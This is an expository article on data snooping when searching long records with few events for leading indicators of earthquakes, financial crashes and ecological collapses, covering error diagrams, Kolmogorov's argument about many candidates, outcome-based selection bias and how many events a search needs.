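# Data snooping in the search for leading indicators of rare, sudden events

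## The problem: a long record, few events and many candidate indicators

A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before an event, early enough to serve as a warning. Seismologists look for such indicators in catalogues of small earthquakes, economists in credit and interest rates, and political scientists in reports of unrest. The usual method is to search a record that includes past events for patterns that came before them. When the events are rare and sudden, even a long record contains only a few for a pattern to match, and there are so many patterns to try that some will match by luck. Data snooping means using the same data both to find a pattern and to judge how good it is.

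In an invented example, a record of 600 months, or fifty years, contains five events, and an analyst tests 1,000 candidate indicators on it. Each indicator signals danger in 60 months chosen at random, so none has any connection with the events. The probability that at least one indicator signals danger at four or more of the five events is still about 37%. An analyst who finds such an indicator could publish it without mentioning the other 999, and correctly report that it caught at least 80% of the events in fifty years while signalling danger only 10% of the time.

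### Terms

- An *event* is one of the rare, sudden occurrences that the analyst wants to forecast. The number of events in the record is m, here 5.
- The *base rate* is how often events occur per unit of time, whatever any indicator signals. Five events in 600 months make one per 120 months.
- A *candidate indicator* is any pattern that somebody tries as a warning sign, complete with its threshold, time window and lead time. Credit growth above 8% and credit growth above 9% are two candidates. The number tried is K, here 1,000.
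- The *alarm fraction*, a, is the share of the record during which an indicator signals danger, here 0.1.
- The *hit rate*, h, is the share of events that fall within an alarm, and the miss rate is 1 − h. The lucky indicator has a hit rate of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.
- The *p-value* of a result is the probability that a worthless indicator would do at least as well by chance.

For a single alarm, Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, calculate the p-value from the cumulative binomial distribution, which treats each event as a coin toss with probability a of a hit. At a = 0.1, four or more hits in five events have a p-value of about 0.00046, or 1 in 2,200. This p-value is correct if the analyst picked the indicator before looking at the events. If the analyst picked the best of 1,000 indicators afterwards, the correct p-value is 37%, about 800 times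 as large.

Financial economists were already writing about data snooping in the late 1980s. In *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, Lo and MacKinlay (1989) cite several such papers, quote the phrase "data-snooping statistics" from the probabilist David Aldous, and say they do not mean to suggest dishonesty. Their working paper was published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 1990. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, used the term for any reuse of data for inference or for choosing a model, and gave a test for the best result of a whole search. Meteorologists use the term "artificial skill", and the simulation study *Artificial Skill and Validation in Meteorological Forecasting* lists small samples among its causes.

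### The error diagram

A hit rate on its own means little, because an alarm that never ends catches every event. Seismologists therefore use the error diagram, or Molchan diagram, which plots each indicator's miss rate against its alarm fraction, the share of time spent under alarm. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008) set out its geometry in *Earthquake Prediction*. A forecaster who never raises an alarm has an alarm fraction of 0 and a miss rate of 1, while one who never lifts it has an alarm fraction of 1 and a miss rate of 0. Someone who raises alarms at random for a share a of the time will, in the long run, catch a share a of the events and miss 1 − a, so all random strategies lie on the straight line between those two points. A perfect forecaster would be at the origin, and useful information moves a point below the line and towards it.

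Two numbers summarise a point on the diagram. The *probability gain*, h/a, is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the probability of an event. In *Earthquake forecasting*, Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets (2013) estimate the probability of an event during an alarm by multiplying the base rate by 1 minus the miss rate and dividing by the alarm fraction, which is the same as multiplying the base rate by the gain. The lucky indicator has a gain of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so it appears to raise the monthly probability from 1 in 120 to 1 in 15, which matches the four events in its 60 alarm months. Even if that gain were real, 14 out of 15 alarm months would be false alarms. The *efficiency* is 1 minus the sum of the miss rate and the alarm fraction. It equals h − a, the share of events caught beyond what random alarms of the same length would catch, and is 0.7 for the lucky indicator.

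In the simplest cost model of Molchan and Keilis-Borok, the best policy is to raise an alarm whenever the current rate of events exceeds the cost of a month of alarm divided by the cost of a missed event. At a rate of 1 in 15, an alarm is worth raising if a missed event costs more than 15 times as much as a month of alarm. But the indicator is worthless, because the true rate in its alarm months is 1 in 120, the same as in all other months. A user who acts on it because a missed event would cost 50 times as much as a month of alarm loses money.

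The alarm fraction needs care where the base rate varies, because an earthquake forecaster can shrink it at will by adding a large region without earthquakes to the map. Molchan and Keilis-Borok discuss a version that weights each region by its rate of events, so that the alarm fraction equals the share of events that the same alarms would catch by chance. Gertsik and colleagues object that this weighting hides the most damaging events, because an earthquake does more damage in a place where nobody has prepared for one. Their point about damage is fair, but the weighting still works as a way to test whether an indicator beats chance. The same problem arises over time if events were more common in some decades than in others.

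A more basic difficulty is that the line of chance describes long-run averages, and there are only five events. With m = 5, the miss rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so an indicator with an alarm fraction of 0.1 cannot have the miss rate of 0.9 that would put it on the line. About 590 of the 1,000 worthless candidates catch no events and fall above the line, while the other 410 or so catch at least one, fall below it, and show a probability gain of 2 or more. With so few events, a point below the line is hardly evidence that an indicator works.

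A high score is also weak evidence that an indicator works. Molchan and Keilis-Borok calculate the efficiency of the best rule that uses only the time since the last earthquake, in a model where earthquakes recur with some regularity. That efficiency is 0.32 if the standard deviation of the intervals is half their mean, and 0.15 if it is three quarters of the mean. The lucky indicator has no predictive value, yet it scores 0.7, higher than the best rule can score by using a real regularity.

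### Why 600 months count as five observations

Six hundred months of data are enough to measure the alarm fraction closely and to see how an indicator behaves in quiet times. But they include only five periods leading up to an event, so the hit rate is based on five trials, or fewer if two of the events were parts of the same crisis. If an indicator scores four hits in five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 28% to above 99%. That interval applies to an indicator chosen in advance and makes no allowance for the search.

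More frequent measurement does not help. Daily readings would turn 600 rows of data into about 18,000 but still leave only five events. Another fifty quiet years would not help either. If the candidates kept the same alarm fraction, the chance that any of them caught at least four of the five events would still be 37%. More events would help. If the original 600 months had contained ten events, the chance that any of the thousand candidates caught eight or more, the same 80% hit rate, would be about 0.04%, roughly a thousandth of the chance with five events.

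The extreme case is a record with only one event. A lecture slide on data mining, *Statistical significance is elusive*, uses the example of the stock market crash of October 19, 1987, when the S&P 500 index lost over 20% in a day. Any trading strategy that happened to be out of the market that day looks good over a period of years that includes it. Its good result depends on that one day, even if its record covers a thousand trading days or more. If 1,000 strategies each hold no shares for a randomly chosen tenth of the time, about 100 of them will avoid the crash by chance and appear to have predicted it.

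Combining indicators makes the shortage of events worse. Gertsik and colleagues point out that dividing each of Q indicators into M levels produces M^Q combinations of levels, most of which will contain no events. Three indicators with ten levels each make 1,000 combinations. Five events can fall into at most five of these, so the estimated probability of an event is zero in at least 995 combinations and is usually based on a single event in the others.

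Molchan and Keilis-Borok describe how seismologists try to overcome the shortage of events by running the same algorithm in many regions at once and pooling the results. Pooling adds events, but the analyst then has to defend the assumption that the same signs come before large earthquakes in every region.

### Kolmogorov's argument

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov identified this problem in weather forecasting in 1933. His paper appears in English as "On the problem of the suitability of forecasting formulas found by statistical methods" in the collection *Probability theory and mathematical statistics*. Gertsik and colleagues restate his argument for earthquakes, where a candidate indicator is a small group of precursors (signs that come before an earthquake) derived only from the earthquake catalogue.

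Set a pass mark for forecasting performance. A worthless candidate will exceed it on a given record with some small probability p, because its values are random and sometimes happen to fit, and it will fail with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent of one another, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The probability that at least one candidate passes by chance approaches 1 as K grows, however small p is. If a candidate needs at least four hits in five to pass, p is 0.00046, and that probability is 37% with a thousand candidates, 90% with five thousand and 99% with ten thousand.

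The winning indicator's chance of passing on any other record is still p, because winning did not change the indicator. The indicator that caught four of the last five events has a 1 in 2,200 chance of doing so again over the next five, and a 59% chance of catching none.

White makes the same point with an old swindle. A newsletter writer tells half of his readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and repeats. If he starts with 1,024 readers, after ten weeks one has seen ten correct forecasts in a row, but the eleventh is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. The swindler knows that he sent all the letters, whereas Lo and MacKinlay observe that the search in research is often spread over many people, each of whom builds on what earlier studies of the same data happened to find. Perhaps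 nobody then knows K.

The assumption of independence is false for most real searches. Two versions of an indicator with neighbouring thresholds are in alarm during nearly the same months, so they pass or fail together. A thousand identical copies of one indicator would have a chance of p, not 37%, of producing a winner. According to Gertsik and colleagues, Kolmogorov held that the large number of candidates makes up for the arbitrariness of the assumption. They add that an analyst can create unlimited candidates by varying the adjustable numbers inside each one. This seems a little hasty, since such variants overlap most, and the chance of finding a winner will therefore approach certainty more slowly than the formula gives. But only the first half of the argument depends on independence between candidates. The second half requires only that the new record be independent of the old one,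 so a winner from a thousand overlapping candidates is no more likely to succeed on the new record than a winner from a thousand separate ones.

*Testing the seismic quiescence hypothesis through retrospective trials of alarm-based earthquake prediction*, a study of the Kurile–Japan subduction zone, includes an evaluation of 210 models on the four earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 to 8.5 between 1988 and 1995. Under the simplifying assumption that all 210 models had no predictive skill, were independent and were in alarm a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one caught three or more of the four earthquakes would have been about 54%. As a safeguard, the study singles out the models that had already done well in an earlier learning period.

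Gertsik and colleagues conclude from Kolmogorov's work that a long list of purely empirical precursors is counter-productive, and that forecasters should rely on precursors that follow from the physics of earthquakes. Their retrospective forecast for California has alarms in 3.4% of the space-time cells and misses 18.2% of the strong earthquakes, a probability gain of about 24. They warn readers not to take this result too seriously, because one of the precursors has too many adjustable parameters and part of the success comes from fitting that particular catalogue.

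Their conclusion goes further than the argument, which assumes that every candidate is worthless. A longer list also has a better chance of including an indicator that works. If one of the thousand catches 80% of events in the long run, it has a 74% chance of catching at least four of these five. But a worthless candidate can reach the same score, and if both have caught four events with the same alarm fraction, the analyst cannot tell them apart from this record.

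## Choosing the events and the periods to compare them with

The five events in the last section's invented record were already marked, but in a real record someone has to identify them. A researcher studying share prices must decide how large a fall counts as a crash, in which month the crash began, whether a second fall a year later is a new crash or part of the first, and which other months to treat as normal for comparison. With so few events, a small change in any of these decisions can make a worthless indicator look good.

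### Severity, onset and clusters

Suppose that a share index fell by at least 15% eight times in the 600 months, and that five of those falls reached 20% and three reached 25%. An indicator that is in alarm a tenth of the time catches the three largest falls and misses the next two. If a crash means a fall of at least 20%, the indicator has three hits in five, with a p-value of 1 in 117. If the analyst then raises the threshold to 25%, the two misses no longer count, and the indicator has three hits in three, with a p-value of 1 in 1,000. If the indicator had also caught the three smallest falls, lowering the threshold to 15% would have given six hits in eight and a p-value of about 1 in 43,000. The analyst could easily defend either change afterwards by arguing that only severe crashes matter or that a larger sample is better.

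A severity threshold restricts the analyst more than case-by-case selection does, because it adds and drops events strictly in order of size. Suppose the pass mark is a hit rate of 80%. If the analyst chose the five crashes in advance, a worthless indicator passes with probability 0.046%. If the analyst may try every threshold that leaves at least three of the eight falls, the probability is about 0.13%. If the analyst may argue case by case about which five of the eight were real crashes, for example by excluding one because a war caused it and another because it was over in a month, the probability reaches 0.50%, eleven times that for the list fixed in advance. Among a thousand independent worthless indicators, case-by-case selection raises the chance that at least one passes from 37% to more than 99%.

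The date chosen for an event's onset determines which months belong to the run-up, the period before the event in which a sign counts as a warning. If an analyst dates a crash from its worst month, the run-up will include the first weeks of falling prices, and almost any measure of market turbulence will appear to predict the crash.

Events that come in clusters need a rule for counting them. Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, and Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, set out a widely used model of the process, called ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence). The rate of earthquakes at time t is

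λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(Mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude Mᵢ directly triggers κ(Mᵢ) others on average, and g describes how its influence fades with time. If the average earthquake directly triggers ρ others, and ρ is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the long-run rate is twice the background rate, so half the earthquakes in the catalogue were triggered by earlier ones, and a list of ten contains only about five that occurred independently.

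Counting every shock separately can credit an indicator with several hits for one lucky coincidence. If two of the lucky indicator's four hits belonged to the same crisis, its real score would be three in four, with a p-value of 1 in 270 instead of 1 in 2,200. Separate counting also makes "a large earthquake happened last week" an excellent indicator, but only because aftershocks follow earthquakes. According to Zhuang and Sornette, clustering and differences in the background rate account for most of what is predictable about the time and place of earthquakes. A simple remedy is to merge any event with the previous one if it starts within a fixed time of it. The length of that time is also adjustable, so the analyst should base it on what is known about how long such crises last.

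### Ordinary months

A sign's value as a warning of rare events depends on how often it appears when no event follows, which researchers can't learn by collecting the events and looking only at what happened before each. Suppose a sign appears in the month before four out of five events, and also in 10% of the 595 months that no event followed. It was then present in 4 months before events and about 60 other months, so the probability that an event follows the sign is 4/64, or about 6%.

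If b is the base rate per month and f is the share of ordinary months that show the sign, the alarm fraction is hb + f(1 − b). The chance that an event follows the sign is still hb divided by the alarm fraction. In the following table, the hit rate h is fixed at 80% and the base rate at 5 in 600, and only f varies.

| Share of ordinary months with the sign | Chance that an event follows the sign |
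|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 40% |

The sign is worthless in the top row, because 0.8% is just the base rate. Someone who has looked only at the run-ups knows that the sign appeared in 80% of them but can't tell which row applies.

Lawyers know a related mistake as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes People v. Collins, in which a mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it. The California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968 because a small probability that an innocent person matches does not mean that a person who matches is equally unlikely to be innocent. In a city of millions, several people might match. With an indicator,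 the mistake is to treat the 80% probability of the sign given an event as the probability of an event given the sign, which is 6%.

The choice of ordinary months can also distort the result. If the sign appears in 80% of run-ups, 2% of the calmer half of ordinary months and 18% of the other half, an analyst who compares the run-ups only with the calmer half will find the sign 40 times as common before events. Compared with all ordinary months, it is 8 times as common. The safest comparison uses every month outside the run-ups and the events themselves, or a random sample of those months.

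The comparison months should also resemble the run-ups in whatever else affects the measurement. Researchers found unusual changes in the upper atmosphere starting a week before the 1999 Hector Mine earthquake in California. *On the reported ionospheric precursor of the 1999 Hector Mine, California earthquake* (2012) reports that a separate analysis attributed the variations near the epicentre to solar and geomagnetic activity. A fair comparison would therefore use weeks with similar solar activity and no earthquake. The time of day can also matter. In *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor*, researchers found that the supposed warning pulses became more frequent when people are most active, and concluded that they came from local human sources.

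Measuring false alarms can change which version of an indicator looks best. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but with a false-positive rate above 50%. A threshold of two standard deviations cut that rate to about 10% and still detected up to 65% of the collapses. An analyst who looked only at how early the warnings came would have picked the first threshold.

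### Collapses that happened by chance

Comparison periods show how often a sign is a false alarm. Selecting cases by their outcome causes a further problem, because a sign can appear before real events and still mislead researchers about what caused them.

Ecologists and climate scientists look for two signs that a system is close to a tipping point. Its fluctuations grow, which raises the variance, and each reading becomes more like the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation. In theory, both happen because the system recovers more slowly from disturbances. Researchers often test these signs on historical records chosen because they contain a sudden change. Boettiger writes on his website that he remarked to Hastings, his doctoral mentor, that this might select changes that happened by chance, and that the selection might make them look like the predicted warnings. Hastings encouraged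 him to demonstrate it.

They simulated a population whose parameters stayed constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. With n individuals and the parameter values they plot, births occur at a rate of 500n²/(n² + 200²) and deaths at a rate of 0.5n + 180. Births exceed deaths between about 250 and 504 individuals, so the population normally stays near 504. If chance fluctuations take it below about 250, which ecologists call the Allee threshold, deaths exceed births and the population dies out.

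Each run lasted 50,000 time units, with a reading every 50, and the population collapsed by chance in 266 runs. Boettiger and Hastings give the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. They also say that a collapse like the one they illustrate occurs in only 1% of simulations, which fits the larger total, since 266 is 1.3% of 20,000. But Boettiger (2012), in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, describes an early batch of 1,000 runs with 129 collapses, so the smaller total is also possible. The main result does not depend on the total, because the comparison is between the 266 collapsed runs and a random sample of all the runs.

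For each collapsed run, they took a stretch of 500 time points that ended just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of 250 points and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau. This statistic is based on every pair of values and ranges from −1, if each later value is lower, to 1, if each later value is higher. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation were both more common before the 266 collapses than in the random sample. Many of the collapsed runs had significantly larger values of tau than surviving runs with the same parameters. A second model, with two stable population sizes above zero, showed a similar bias.

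A stable population is very unlikely to drift slowly down to the collapse threshold, because births pull it back more strongly the further it falls below its usual size. The few populations that collapse do so through a quick, almost unbroken series of losses. During this decline, each reading is close to the last one and far from the usual level, which raises both the autocorrelation and the variance. The decline fills more of the moving window as the window nears the end of the record, so both indicators rise. The trend may not show a decline that is very short compared with the window or the time between readings.

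Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because the pull back towards the stable size was strong and a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the forecast. This seems right, although a population that has already lost many of its members is somewhat more likely to collapse soon than one at its usual size, so the sign carries a little information. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any large chance deviation can mislead in this way, whether or not a collapse follows. It also argues that such deviations must be fast, so the warning and any response to it would have to be fast too. Someone who mistakes the rising variance for slow deterioration will expect more time than there is, and will look for a cause that does not exist.

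The 266 runs produced no such bias in a model-based test. This test fits an approximate model of a system approaching a tipping point and estimates how fast it is approaching, instead of looking for any rise in variance or autocorrelation. The estimate should be negative if the system is approaching a tipping point and about zero if it is stable, and none of the 266 estimates differed from zero. The test is stricter because the data have to match one particular pattern of change, but Boettiger and Hastings warn that it is still not immune to the fallacy. Since every run had constant parameters, the result covers only false alarms and does not show how often the test would detect a population that really was approaching a tipping point.

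An analyst who knew the population's stable size could remove the bias by ending the record when the population began its final descent from that size. But in real data nobody knows the stable size exactly, and it changes if the system is approaching a tipping point. Ending the record early would also remove part of any real warning. Boettiger and Hastings therefore recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, in which the researcher keeps all the copies, not just those that collapsed. This is possible for laboratory populations and some lakes, but not for financial crises.

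False warnings can also come from the systems themselves rather than from how an analyst selects the cases. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs but never have a sudden transition. A comparison group of quiet, stable systems would leave these out.

### GPS signals before large earthquakes

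In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that large earthquakes seem to begin with about two hours of slow, accelerating slip on the fault. They compared the time before these earthquakes with other periods, but other researchers soon questioned the result.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024) describe the method and answer the critics in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* They used 3,026 GPS records covering the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The records came from stations within 500 km of the earthquakes and gave a position every five minutes. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip where the earthquake later started. They multiplied this expected movement by the recorded movement, gave less weight to noisy stations, and added up the results. The sum rose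 in the last two hours. Its final value, averaged over 1 hour 50 minutes, was 1.82 times the highest value in the preceding 46 hours, and the averaged curve rose at each of its last 23 points.

They repeated the calculation on 100,000 sets of records from random times. The ratio was at least 1.82 in 0.3% of the sets, the run of rising points was at least as long as in the run-ups in 0.8%, and both happened together in 0.03%. They could not have calculated these percentages from the run-ups alone.

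Bradley and Hubbard replied in July 2023 on their website, Earthquake Insights, without peer review. GPS stations in the same network share some of their measurement errors. Owen (2023) reports in *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* that the two-hour signal disappeared when Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the errors common to each network. In a second post, they produced the same signal using only noise from distant stations.

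Bletery and Nocquet confirmed both findings, using the 31 earthquakes that had at least ten stations more than 200 km away. They then argued that the correction might remove a real signal along with the noise. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to noise from the previous day. The correction removed that signal too. But they report that the result depends heavily on which stretch of noise they use, and that the correction usually makes the artificial signal easier to see. The test therefore shows that the correction could have removed a real signal, but not that this is likely.

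Another of their tests addresses the objection more directly. They kept the readings from the actual run-ups and shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. This shuffle leaves errors shared by a whole network in the data. The ratio was as high as with the true arrangement in 6.5% of the shuffles, or 8% when the 2011 Tohoku earthquake was excluded. Both figures are much weaker evidence than 0.03%, and neither would pass the usual 5% test. The typical shuffle still gave a ratio of 1.23, which they take as a sign that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. In their favour, the ratio was highest when they assumed the earthquakes' true locations, and it was high only for slip directions close to the true ones.

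The 90 earthquakes also contributed very unequally. With weights that allow for noise, the 2010 Baja California earthquake supplied 19.8% of the total. Three shocks of the Tohoku sequence (a foreshock, the main earthquake and an aftershock) entered as separate events and together supplied about a quarter. The effective sample size, commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, was roughly a dozen equally weighted earthquakes, or about eight if the three Tohoku shocks count as one. Bletery and Nocquet found that the signal remained when any single earthquake was removed but weakened strongly without the three with the most weight. They point out that those were also the best-recorded events, in which a real signal would have been easiest to see.

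Clustering also affects the comparison windows. The Tohoku foreshock struck 51 hours before the main earthquake, so the 48-hour run-up began only three hours after the foreshock, when the ground may still have been moving. Few windows drawn at random begin just after a large earthquake. In 2023, the two researchers also described an apparent oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake as exceptional. They later traced the oscillation to a constant offset, probably caused by continuing slip after the foreshock, and withdrew the interpretation. Windows that began a few hours after other large earthquakes would have matched this run-up more closely.

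Adding more recent earthquakes, for a total of 109, raised the ratio to 2.1 but sharply shortened the run of rising points. The 109 include the original 90, so this is not a separate test. Bletery and Nocquet call the averaging time arbitrary and now regard the count of rising points as a poor measure. This also weakens the 0.03% figure, which combined both measures. They consider early slip entirely plausible but say the signal's origin is hard to settle. At present, shared noise looks at least as good an explanation. Even a real signal would be no use as a warning, because it shows up only in the sum over many earthquakes whose times and places are already known.

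### Labels that depend on the outcome

Some signs can be identified only after the event. A foreshock is an earthquake followed by a larger one nearby, and Owen explains that no known feature distinguishes it from an ordinary earthquake at the time. The Tohoku foreshock was itself large enough to count as one of the 90 events, but it could be called a foreshock only after the main earthquake struck two days later.

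In the ETAS model, the magnitude of each triggered earthquake is independent of everything that came before, so a foreshock is just an earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one, directly or through other earthquakes. That many large earthquakes have foreshocks is therefore a fact only about past large earthquakes. To turn it into an indicator, an analyst has to define the sign without reference to what followed, for example as any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and then count every such earthquake, including the majority that led to nothing larger. The same applies to the "first bank failure of the crisis" or the "protest that started the war", because defining a sign by the event that followed it leaves its false alarms out of the record.

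The date when the analyst stops collecting data can have a similar effect. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, considers forecasts of the form "this will happen by a given date". Such a forecast is settled as soon as the event happens, but otherwise stays open until the deadline. The forecasts settled by the date data collection stops therefore include too many events that came surprisingly early.

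Suppose an indicator raises alarms in twenty countries at the same time, and each alarm has a 20% chance of being followed by a crisis within two years, spread evenly over that time. After six months, one country on average has had its crisis and the other nineteen alarms are still open. Anyone who scores only the settled alarms will report a hit rate of 100%. The correct rate is 20%, but nobody can observe it until the two years are over.

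Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Until the last deadline had passed, even this forecaster appeared to give probabilities that were too low. He then looked for the effect in 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Only 35 had deadlines after August 2024, when he collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had already done. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

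Lehmann's earthquake example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 forecast for California, which covers thirty years. In 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes reached magnitude 7.1 in an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. Scoring the forecast now would count Ridgecrest against it but could not yet give it credit for the areas that will have had no such earthquake by 2038. His remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline falls after the data were collected, even if its outcome is already known. If a forecaster gives a separate probability for each year, the years that have passed can be scored without waiting for the rest.

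### Choices to write down before the search

An analyst can write these decisions on one page and give a dated copy to someone else before testing any indicator. For crashes in the share index, the page might contain the following.

- *Severity.* A crash is a fall of at least 20% from the highest month-end value of the previous twelve months. I will also report results for 15% and 25%, whatever they show.
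- *Onset.* The crash begins in the month after that highest value.
- *Clusters.* A fall that begins within 24 months of an earlier onset belongs to the earlier crash.
- *Run-up.* A sign counts as a warning if it appears in the twelve months before the onset.
- *Comparison months.* These are all months outside the run-ups, except the 24 months that start with each onset. No month drops out because it was unusual.
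- *Definition of signs.* Every sign uses only information that was available in the month concerned, and its definition does not mention crashes.
- *Doubtful cases.* A colleague who has not seen any indicator decides them and records the reason.
- *End of the record.* Alarms from the last twelve months do not count, even if a crash has already followed one of them.

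## Counting the candidates and adjusting for their number

An analyst who fixed the events and the comparison months in advance still has to report K, the number of candidates she tried. Four hits in five events can be strong evidence or none at all, depending on K, and it is easy to report a K that is far too small.

### What to include in K

Suppose an analyst starts with ten monthly series, such as credit growth, house prices and the yield on government bonds. She tries each in five forms (its level, its change over a year, its distance from trend and so on), with two alarm thresholds, two averaging windows and five lead times. She would probably say that she studied ten indicators, but the number of candidates, K, is 10 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 1,000. If she also tries defining a crash as a fall of 15%, 20% or 25%, K rises to 3,000. Combining indicators adds far more candidates, because 1,000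 indicators make 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs, and each pair gives two rules, since the alarm can require both indicators or either one.

Searches of company accounts for signs of future share returns have produced thousands or even millions of candidates. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, describes one search that applied 76 simple transformations to 240 accounting variables and produced 18,000 signals. Another took growth rates, ratios and all combinations of the form (x₁ − x₂)/x₃ from 185 variables and produced 2.4 million.

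Candidates the analyst dropped along the way also count. If she plots all 1,000 against the crashes, keeps the 20 that look promising and tests only those on the same crashes, K is still 1,000. The statistician David Freedman showed that in regression, someone who keeps only the variables that look good in a first fit, and then fits again, will reliably get significant results even if no variable has anything to do with the outcome (recounted in Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*).

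Looking at charts is a form of testing too. In his Nobel lecture, the physicist Luis Alvarez described a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

The count should also include other people's searches. In 1968, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, any of which might look like a new particle. Chance alone produces a bump of four standard deviations (4σ) about once in 32,000 tries, so the field should have expected about three a year even if there was nothing to find. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ, which chance would produce about once in 35 years.

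Physicists have not settled how far the count should extend. Grosso and colleagues point out that a 3σ bump may be noteworthy to the student who ran one analysis but unremarkable to the head of an experiment that ran hundreds. Physicists usually correct only for the analysis in the paper and rely on the 5σ threshold to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues ask authors to state which count they used.

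Forecasters of rare events have a stronger reason than particle physicists to include each other's searches when they count candidates. Physicists can often collect data from new collisions, but economists looking for signs of financial crises all study much the same few crises. The best published indicator has therefore been selected from all the candidates those economists tried.

### When one test counts as many

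Choices made after seeing the data add to K even if the analyst ran only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of arriving at a p-value. A researcher may have only one possible test; choose one of several before seeing the data; look at the data, choose the test that seems to suit them and run only that one; or run all the tests and report the best result. Researchers who face criticism tend to think they are being accused of the last, and reply that they ran only one test, as if they had chosen it in advance. Gelman and Loken think that most of them chose it in good faith after seeing the data.

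The p-value is still wrong in that case. It is supposed to measure how often worthless data would give such a good result, but the researcher would have chosen another test if the data had been different. One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. The study found no overall relationship, but the link between thicker arms and opposition to redistribution was stronger among men of high socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this pattern became significant only when the researchers removed two questionnaire items that they judged unreliable there. Gelman and Loken accept that each decision may have been sensible, but they are sure that the researchers could also have explained an overall relationship in either direction if they had found one.

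An analyst might see on a chart that credit growth peaked about nine months before most of the crashes in her data. She sets the lead time to nine months, runs one test and gets four hits in five. If the peaks had come fifteen months before, she would have chosen fifteen, probably with an equally good economic explanation. In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated that readers of a p-value need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but called this insufficient, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have done if the data had been different.

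Nobody can know exactly how many tests an analyst might have run, and Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for tests they never ran. But the analyst can list the options she would have been willing to defend. Four choices with three options each make 81 versions, and multiplying the uncorrected p-value of 0.00046 by 81 gives a corrected p-value of at most 3.7%. A fifth choice with three options would raise this limit to 11%.

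### How many events a search needs

The figures for the running example come from the binomial distribution. If a worthless indicator is in alarm for a share a of the time, the probability that it catches exactly j of m separate events is

C(m, j) aʲ (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j events out of m. With a = 0.1 and m = 5, it catches all five with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. It catches exactly four with probability 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and exactly three with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding these up from the top gives the p-values in the table, and Kolmogorov's formula gives the last column.

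| Events caught, out of five | One worthless candidate | Expected number among 1,000 | Chance of at least one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| At least four | 0.00046 | 0.46 | 37% |
| At least three | 0.0086 | 8.6 | over 99.9% |

After a search of a thousand candidates, a perfect record is still fairly strong evidence, while a single miss makes the result unremarkable. It is possible to calculate in advance how many events a search of a given size needs. The chance that any of K worthless candidates catches all m events is at most K × aᵐ. Requiring this to be no more than 5% and taking logarithms gives

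m ≥ ln(20K) / ln(1/a).

For K = 1,000 and a = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.90/2.30 = 4.3, so the record must contain at least five events. For K = 1,000,000 it is 7.3, so eight are enough. A search a thousand times larger needs only three more events, because each extra hit makes a perfect record ten times less likely by chance. Although an analyst can test a million more candidates in an afternoon, three more financial crises may take decades to occur.

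If the best candidate misses some events, it needs more events to survive the 5% correction. The next table gives the minimum number, still with an alarm fraction of 0.1.

| K | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

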